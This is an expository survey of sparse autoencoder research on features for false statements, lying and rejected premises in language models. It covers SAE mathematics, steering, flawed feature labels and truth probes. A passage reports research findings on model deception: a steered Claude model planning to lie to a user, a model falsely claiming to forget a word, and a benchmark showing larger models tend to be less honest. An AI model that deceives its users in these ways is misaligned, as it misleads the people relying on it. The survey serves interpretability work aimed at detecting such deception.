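# Sparse autoencoder features for false statements and rejected premises in language models

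## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what "false" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into parts, called features, that people can examine separately. Each feature is one entry in a large learned dictionary and has a direction and an activation strength, which is zero most of the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for errors in computer code and several for lying and deception. Other researchers have since reported features that respond to false statements, names unfamiliar to the model, situations that look fake and the model's own mistakes.

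A reliable internal signal of falsehood could flag a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. Whether sparse autoencoder features provide one depends on what each feature tracks and whether changing it changes what the model writes. There is much more direct evidence on false statements and wrong answers than on models rejecting a false assumption in a question.

### From the residual stream to a dictionary

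A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer in turn as reading from this vector and adding its output back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

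The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Single neurons inside the layers are also hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. If that is right, a readable description of the residual stream vector needs a dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions.

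An SAE learns such a dictionary in two steps. The encoder takes the residual stream vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned vector that measures how far $x$ points the feature's way, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

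$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to rebuild.

SAE designs differ mainly in the rule $\sigma$. The older one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Because ReLU alone leaves many small positive values, training adds a penalty on the total strength of the features:

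$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage: it also pulls down the strengths that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values at each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

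$$\sigma(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and training penalises only the number of active features. That number can vary from token to token, which TopK does not allow. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lists the leading designs as JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a TopK variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues chose JumpReLU for the SAEs they trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

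Training rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately from a few features. None of these losses includes a term for truth, lies or any other concept. People name the features afterwards, often with an automatic label, which is a short description that another language model writes from texts that activate the feature.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with only three dimensions and the vector $x = (3, 1, 2)$. The dictionary has four features, each with a direction of length 1:

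- A: $(1, 0, 0)$
- B: $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$
- C: $(0, 1, 0)$
- D: $(-0.6, 0, 0.8)$

For simplicity, let the encoder vectors equal the decoder directions, with all offsets at zero. The encoder's raw values are then 3.0 for A, 2.2 for B, 1.0 for C and −0.2 for D. Plain ReLU would remove only D. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps A and B, and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5. The decoder adds up the two survivors:

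$$\hat{x} = 3.0 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76)$$

The reconstruction error is $(0, -0.32, 0.24)$, and its squared length is 0.16. If C had also stayed on, the squared error would have risen to 1.8, because C and B overlap and the decoder would have added the same part of $x$ twice.

Real dictionaries are much larger and leave more out. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had between 1 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about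 as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So a concept that appears in no feature may still be present in the part of the model's activity that the SAE does not reconstruct.

### Removing a feature and turning it up

Watching when a feature is active shows only what it accompanies. To learn whether it affects the output, researchers change the residual stream while the model runs and let the later layers carry on from the altered vector. Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

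$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Steering takes two forms. One fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value $c$, which many papers call clamping:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The other adds a multiple of the decoder direction, whatever the feature's current strength:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

In the worked example, ablating B gives $(3, -0.32, 0.24)$, fixing B at 6 gives $(3, 3.28, 5.04)$, and adding B's direction six times gives $(3, 4.6, 6.8)$. Fixing B at 6 also changes its neighbours, as interventions on a single feature usually do. Running the new vector through the encoder gives raw values of 3.28 for C and 2.23 for D, so both now pass the threshold of 1.5.

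Results also depend on how a paper handles the reconstruction error and which units it uses for the push. The formulas above leave the error in place, as Templeton and colleagues do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead pass on only the decoder's output, which drops the error. In the Claude study, "5×" means five times the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training data. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales the push to the typical length of the residual stream vector, which was about 772 at the layer tested in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A push of 400 is therefore about half the vector's length in the Gemma model and about eleven times its length in the Llama model. The same study repeats its pushes along random directions, since a large enough disturbance of any kind will change what a model writes.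 A random-feature control serves the same purpose with randomly chosen features.

The size of an edit can also make its result hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push features beyond any value seen in ordinary text to get interesting effects, and at around 100 times the maximum the model broke down into repetition. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) points out that edits this large may recruit pathways the model does not ordinarily use, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

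The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has been tested both by checking which inputs activate it and by changing its activation. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on code asserting something provably false, such as 1 == 2. Clamping the feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to minus five times the maximum on a program with a bug made the model give the output the program would have produced without the bug.

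### Linear probes and AUROC

The main rival to an SAE feature is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train with labels. They collect, say, true and false statements, record the residual stream on each, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for false statements and near 0 for true ones. The vector $w$ is a direction, like $d_i$, and in this case it is one form of what the literature calls a truth direction. The difference lies in where the directions come from: a probe's training aims at a concept chosen in advance, while a feature's training aims at none.

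Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to steering with directions built by subtracting the model's average activity on counterexamples from its average activity on examples. The features steered the model usefully in all seven cases tested, and the other directions did so in two. The comparison was biased towards the features, because the researchers chose cases where feature steering had already worked and built each of the other directions from only a handful of examples. They accept that other methods may do as well or better with more data.

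Many studies compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a falsehood detector gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible false-true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half, which matters for sparse features. A feature that is active on one in ten false statements and on no true ones is always right when it is active, but its AUROC is only 0.55.

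### Five things that papers call false

A high AUROC for "falsehood" means little without knowing what the positive cases were. Papers group at least five different things under that label. The table uses the same fact throughout, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%.

| What is meant | Example sentence | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrue statement | "The US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%." | It contradicts the facts, whoever wrote it. |
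| Wrong answer | "The US poverty rate in 2020 was 14%." | The model gives this figure when someone simply asks. |
| Knowingly false answer | "We are proud that poverty fell to 4% in 2020." | The model writes this for a press release, though it answers 11.4% when someone simply asks. |
| False premise | "Why did US poverty fall below 5% in 2020?" | The question takes an untrue claim for granted. |
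| Premise rejection | "It did not fall below 5%; the rate was 11.4%." | The reply corrects the question instead of explaining the supposed fall. |

The poverty figure comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test that separates wrong answers from lies. The researchers first put a fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Then they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a belief that differs from the facts as an inaccuracy, and a statement that differs from the belief as a lie if it is made so that someone will accept it. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), a difference that a test combining accuracy and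 honesty would have hidden.

The distinction also matters for SAE research because a model that gives 14% as its honest best answer may not represent the figure as wrong, so a feature that detects untrue statements could fail to activate. The same holds for much confabulation, where a model fluently invents an answer it doesn't know, although its activations might still reflect the gap in knowledge. MASK does not settle what a model represents internally, because it infers belief from answers without examining the residual stream.

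False premises are harder to spot than false statements because nobody asserts them. The annotation guidelines in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) give the example of asking whether Thomas has found out that Anna skipped school. The question presupposes that she did, and a plain yes or no leaves that assumption unchallenged. The wording of a request also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims into requests ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% when the request was a demand.

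Studies define premise rejection differently. Under the grading instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reply counts if it corrects the premise, rejects it outright or suitably reframes the question, even implicitly. Che and Li group replies that reject the premise with refusals, expressions of uncertainty and claims of inability as "knowledge abstention". A feature that raises abstention by their measure might therefore make the model say "I don't know" more often without affecting whether it notices a false premise.

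### What a feature for lying would show

One experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet examined something close to a knowingly false answer. When a user asks the model to forget a word, it says it has, although its architecture makes this impossible. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas active just before the reply. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it cannot forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate reply. The experiment used a single prompt, and the researchers did not establish that the model represented its original claim as untrue.

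In their introduction, Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of features for deception, because "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying" are different things. Any model trained on human writing needs some representation of lying to predict the many stories of betrayal in that writing. The researchers also found evidence that Claude is capable of lying. When they clamped a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Neither the existence of these features nor the clamping result shows that the model lies when nobody is interfering with it. Templeton and colleagues also say in the abstract that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

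## How candidate features are found, named and checked

SAE dictionaries contain from about ten thousand to many millions of features, too many to read through, so researchers looking for a falsehood feature start with a shortlist. They make one by comparing how active each feature is on two sets of text, by training a classifier limited to a few features, or by searching the features' automatically generated labels. Each method can shortlist a feature for reasons unrelated to truth.

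### Comparing two sets of text

Contrastive selection starts from two collections of text, one with the property of interest and one without it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a typical version, which they apply to written-out reasoning. For every text they record the highest strength a feature reaches at any token. They then compare the feature's averages on the two collections using Cohen's $d$:

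$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_2$ are the feature's average strengths in the two collections, and $s$ measures how much the strengths vary within the collections. A feature that averages 6 on false statements and 4 on true ones, with $s = 2.5$, has a $d$ of 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. The researchers rank every feature in the dictionary by $d$ and keep the highest-ranked ones.

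The ranking picks up any difference between the collections, intended or not. Reasoning traces are full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". The method keeps only the highest strength in each text, so one such word can give the whole text a high score.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for the cue instead of the behaviour. In their model, every reasoning text adds a fixed cue of strength $a$ along one direction, and the reasoning itself adds a part of typical length $b$, spread at random over many other directions. In their idealised SAE, a penalty $\lambda$ on feature strengths subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each strength and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue has a strength of 0.7 left. The reasoning part has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, so almost all of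 it falls below the cut-off of 0.3, and by their theorem at most 0.3% of its squared length remains on average.

They prove a similar result for TopK. They present the model only as motivation for their experiments because it omits how SAEs train. The argument assumes that the behaviour is spread over many directions. If a language model represented falsehood along a single direction, the penalty would preserve that direction as readily as it preserves a cue.

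### Letting a classifier choose

Sparse logistic regression needs labelled examples, say true and false statements, and the strength of every feature on each one. It is a linear probe that reads feature strengths instead of the residual stream, with a penalty on its weights:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot f_n + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

For statement $n$, $f_n$ is the list of feature strengths, and $y_n$ is 1 if the statement is false and −1 if it is true. A classifier learns to predict $y_n$ from $f_n$, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to exactly zero. The result is a few weighted features and their combined accuracy on new examples. Chanin (2026) audited the standard tests of SAE quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that a version of this method, run on 113 labelled datasets, was the most reliable.

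Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features contains no information about truth, and someone tests each feature on 100 true and 100 false statements. By a rough calculation that assumes the features are independent and rarely zero, a typical feature's AUROC would be within about 0.04 of 0.5, but the best one would reach about 0.66. Testing that feature on statements that weren't used to choose it would show that its high score was due to chance.

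A feature can have a large weight in a probe without influencing the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example with two numbers that are always equal, where only the second affects the output. A probe that reads the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first does nothing. They found something similar when Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of importance had picked out 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked one barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration, but their measurements on four models support the same conclusion. Ranking features by how closely their directions match a probe's could also favour features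 that have little effect on the output.

### Searching the labels

In a label search, which needs no dataset, the researcher types in a word such as "lie" and gets back features whose automatic labels match. Neuronpedia is a public website with a dashboard for each feature of many open models. One dashboard shows feature 33610 at layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labeled this feature "will not lie".

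According to the description of Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method, the labelling model receives only the token at the feature's peak in each text, the 24 tokens around it, and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next word. For the feature labelled "will not lie", the promoted tokens are mostly forms of "say" and "admit", including the Chinese word for "say". This feature is active on 0.014% of tokens, which would be about 180 tokens in the dashboard's sample of 10,000 chatbot prompts of 128 tokens each.

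Excerpts in which somebody promises not to lie would justify the label as a description of the wording near the peak. They would not establish that the speaker was telling the truth, or that the model distinguishes honest promises from empty ones. They also would not show how many similar promises leave the feature inactive, since the list includes only texts that activate it. The promoted words suggest that the feature may track only a turn of phrase, because "I won't lie" often introduces a frank remark, as do "I have to say" and "I must admit". This is a guess from a short list of words. Testing it would require texts that use the phrase where honesty is not at issue, and texts about honesty that don't use the phrase.

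Labels can also miss how a feature affects the next token. Neuronpedia reports that older labelling methods, which mainly use the token where the feature is most active, usually fail on features that lead the model to write a particular token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one such feature "citation numbers", although the token after the peak was always "8". A newer method, which lists the following tokens separately, produced the label "say 8".

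Some labels are bad. The method that produced the label "will not lie" has also recently produced "M", for a feature whose sample text concerns monogamy, and "study what", for one whose sample text names a restaurant in Modena. Another label field contains a long passage of the labelling model's working notes. A label search will miss relevant features with labels like these, and it will return features that are less relevant than their labels suggest.

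### How a label gets a score

Many projects score a feature's label by testing whether another model can use it to predict when the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2024) describes the original test, in which GPT-4 read the label and guessed how strongly the feature activated at each token. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real strengths. Another test, called detection, takes less compute because the model only has to identify which whole texts activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, mixes random texts with activating texts drawn from the feature's full range of activation strengths, including weak ones.

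Korznikov and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the texts that most activate a feature and write a short description of it. A second copy of the model then sees the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. The score is the share of these texts it sorts correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

A label that is too broad can easily pass this test when the texts are random. For example, a feature might respond only to the word "myth" but be labelled "false claims". Few random texts contain the word or discuss a false claim, so the label would still predict the feature's activity well and score highly. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and proposed testing them on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones.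 For a falsehood label, these would include false claims in plain wording.

Such tests measure only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues therefore added intervention scoring, which rates how well a label explains the effects of changing the feature. This method accounted for some features that the other scores had missed.

### What happened to the "reasoning features"

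Ma and colleagues tested features found by contrastive selection in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The six models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families and included a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two reasoning datasets were a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning and a set of 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. The researchers compared these with general web text. The top 100 features separated reasoning text from web text well, with an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations.

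The researchers then looked up the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text, usually three per 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by the largest effect. In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. In the middle of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text.

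The 45–90% range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and taking the best of eight attempts makes an effect easier to find. Large effects ($d \geq 0.8$) appeared in 23–66% of candidates. The two Gemma 2 models were much less sensitive, with 43–56% of their candidates reacting at all and at most 8% reacting strongly.

Candidates that did not react went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro read the tokens and texts that activated a feature most strongly, proposed what the feature might be detecting, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that was meant to keep activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind.

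One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on simple division problems, such as sharing 17 candies between two children, and on instructions for checking tyre pressure that began "First, I need to determine". A paraphrase of the candy problem without the first-person planning did not activate it. None of the 248 features that went through this procedure in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of 117 from the other three models.

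The test is strict, because a feature fails if a determined search finds a few exceptions. The model that wrote the counterexamples also judged them. Some of the texts that supposedly lack reasoning, such as the one about tyres, do contain a plan, so they could be disputed as counterexamples. The paraphrases are stronger evidence, because they kept the reasoning but barely activated the feature. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast, and allow that a model may spread its reasoning over many features.

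In a small steering study with an odd result, three features in Gemma 3 12B were pushed by twice their maximum strength. The steered model was tested on the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Test | No steering | Pushing feature 1053 | Pushing feature 0 | Pushing feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
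| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes "minimal", but that is true only of feature 578. The other two cut the GPQA score below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer. Without a random-feature control, nobody can tell whether the push disturbed reasoning in particular or the model in general.

### Cue words for falsehood

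A search for falsehood features could instead find features for words such as "false", "myth" and "actually", just as the search for reasoning features found features for "wait" and "first, I need to". This is an inference, since Ma and colleagues did not test falsehood features. People who write about a false claim are often correcting it, so these words often appear near false claims. A researcher who compared fact-checking articles with encyclopedia entries would probably find features for these words, and a labelling model might well name one of those features "false claims".

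| | With a cue word | Without a cue word |
|---|---|---|
| True | "It is actually Canberra that is Australia's capital." | "Canberra is Australia's capital." |
| False | "It is actually Sydney that is Australia's capital." | "Sydney is Australia's capital." |

A falsehood feature should be active on the bottom row, and a feature for the cue word should be active on the left column. If the false examples in a dataset mostly contain cue words and the true ones mostly do not, either feature will separate them. Plain matched statements, as in the right column, remove this problem but leave others. For example, Sydney and "capital" appear together less often than Canberra and "capital", so a feature for unusual word combinations would also separate the two sentences.

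Searches for premise-rejection features seem even more likely to pick up wording instead. A reply that corrects a question is likely to open with "actually" or "there is no", so comparing such replies with ordinary answers may turn up a feature for those opening words. Comparing the questions avoids this problem, because a question with a false premise can differ from one with a true premise by only a word or two.

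### Random baselines

If SAE training discovers the concepts a language model uses, trained SAEs should easily outperform SAEs that cannot learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted versions. One froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder vectors at theirs. The third and least restricted let each decoder direction move slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They trained these alongside normal SAEs, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

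The handicapped SAEs came close to the normal ones on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test changes, for example, the country the model assigns to Paris and checks that its answer about the language spoken there stays the same. The gap in classification is about 0.03. Chanin's audit found that, on an SAE from the same layer of the same model, two single runs of that test had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable.

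The mildest version, which did best overall, is not fully random. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have moved by 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. With fully random decoder directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, but single-feature classification reached 0.70, the same as a normal SAE at the same setting. The classification result is more worrying for falsehood research, because a feature that sorts true from false statements fairly well could appear in a dictionary of random directions.

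Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real models behave similarly, a rare concept such as a question's false premise may never get its own feature. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

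### Testing Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) checks two claims from the Claude study using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. The claims are that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer the model. The paper uses public SAEs for all 32 layers, with labels by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. More abstract features, including one for regret and sadness, also behaved as their labels suggested.

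Other labels failed on simple inputs. A feature at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on the exposure setting of a camera. Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

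Features with the same label did not always behave alike. Three features at different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and steered the model differently. The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Weak steering with a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and stronger steering was needed to change it to tennis.

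Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand from a single small model, so their study can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The examples do show that automatic labelling easily misses them. The "coffin" mistake is obvious because everyone knows what coffee is. A feature labelled "false statements" that responds to "myth" or "rumour" would be much harder to catch, since many of its activating texts would be about false statements.

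### What better selection recovers

Several researchers reply that the usual ways of choosing features make them look worse than they are. Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. The input score measures whether the feature is active on those tokens, and the output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. In Gemma 2 models, steering worked far better with features that had high output scores. It worked poorly with features that had high input scores, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

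Guo and colleagues choose features by their predicted effect. They compute the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the change in an output $F$ for a small change in each number of the residual stream, and multiply it by the planned edit $\Delta$:

$$\text{effect} \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

Among ablations that had any effect, this approximation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were correct in 17–35%, which is below half because predicting no change counted as a miss. The approximation works only for modest edits. At five times a feature's maximum strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

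Feature labels can also be improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took their labels from human-labelled data and got much better steering than an earlier benchmark had reported, though not as good as prompting the model.

These results counter the claim that SAE features are useless for steering. They are weaker evidence of what a feature represents, because a feature that reliably makes a model write "myth" would have a high output score even if it had nothing to do with whether a statement is true.

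### Checks for a claimed falsehood feature

The failures above suggest some minimum checks. A feature meant only as a detector can skip the last one.

- It separates true from false statements on topics and in formats that played no part in choosing it, and its discoverers report how well a linear probe does on the same statements.
- It stays inactive when someone adds "false", "myth" or "actually" to true statements.
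- It stays active when someone rewords false statements without changing what they claim.
- It tells false statements from their near neighbours, such as surprising truths, denials, fiction and sentences about unfamiliar people.
- It beats the best feature that the same search finds in an SAE with random directions.
- Changing it within its normal range of strengths affects whether the model's answers are true, and changing random features by the same amount does not.

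## Features that respond to false statements

Most evidence on how language models represent false statements comes from linear probes and similar methods that don't use SAEs. This evidence shows that the residual stream contains a truth-related signal that an SAE could find. It also shows that a direction can separate true from false statements almost perfectly while tracking something other than truth, such as whether two words usually go together.

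### True and false statements in the residual stream

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models thousands of simple statements built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". To find where the model represents a statement's truth, they ended a prompt with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the residual stream vector at one token and layer with the vector from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the vectors at the end of the statement moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Information about the whole statement therefore seems to collect there before the model answers.

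At that position, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one subject also worked on others. Those trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

A model could produce this pattern just by tracking how likely a text is, because true statements are usually more likely than false ones. But negation can reverse this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model rates "France" as the most likely country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 across the affirmative city statements and −0.63 across the negated ones. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative,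 so the models represent more than how likely a text is.

Marks and Tegmark then tried to change how the model labelled statements. They took the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the vectors for false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13B model, this edit scored 0.85, and the reverse edit, which makes true statements look false, scored 0.97. The same edits using the direction from a logistic-regression probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although that probe classified statements about as accurately as one based on the difference in averages.

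A direction built in the same way from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it predicts truth poorly. So a direction can change the model's answer without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. A signal learned this way might partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text is.

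### Why "not" calls for two directions

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the residual stream vector at the end of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for statements of the same topic and form. The sign $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, true statements have higher values than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower values if they are negated.

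Suppose the two directions are at right angles, with $t_G = (2, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 3)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would find their sum, $t_A = (2, 3)$. The table gives each sentence's position relative to $\mu$ and its score, which is the dot product of that position with $t_A$.

| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
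| "Paris is in Italy." (false) | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
| "Paris is not in Italy." (true) | +1 | −1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |
| "Paris is not in France." (false) | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |

The probe classifies the affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, because the value in the $\tau p$ column is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whether or not the sentence is true. The model's activity along $t_P$ therefore reflects whether the claim would be true without the word "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found this signal in a Llama 2 model along a separate direction, orthogonal to the directions for truth and for the presence of negation.

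When $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated sentence is $\tau(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2)$. The probe therefore ranks true negated sentences above false ones if $t_G$ is longer, ranks them in the reverse order if $t_P$ is longer, and cannot separate them if the lengths are equal.

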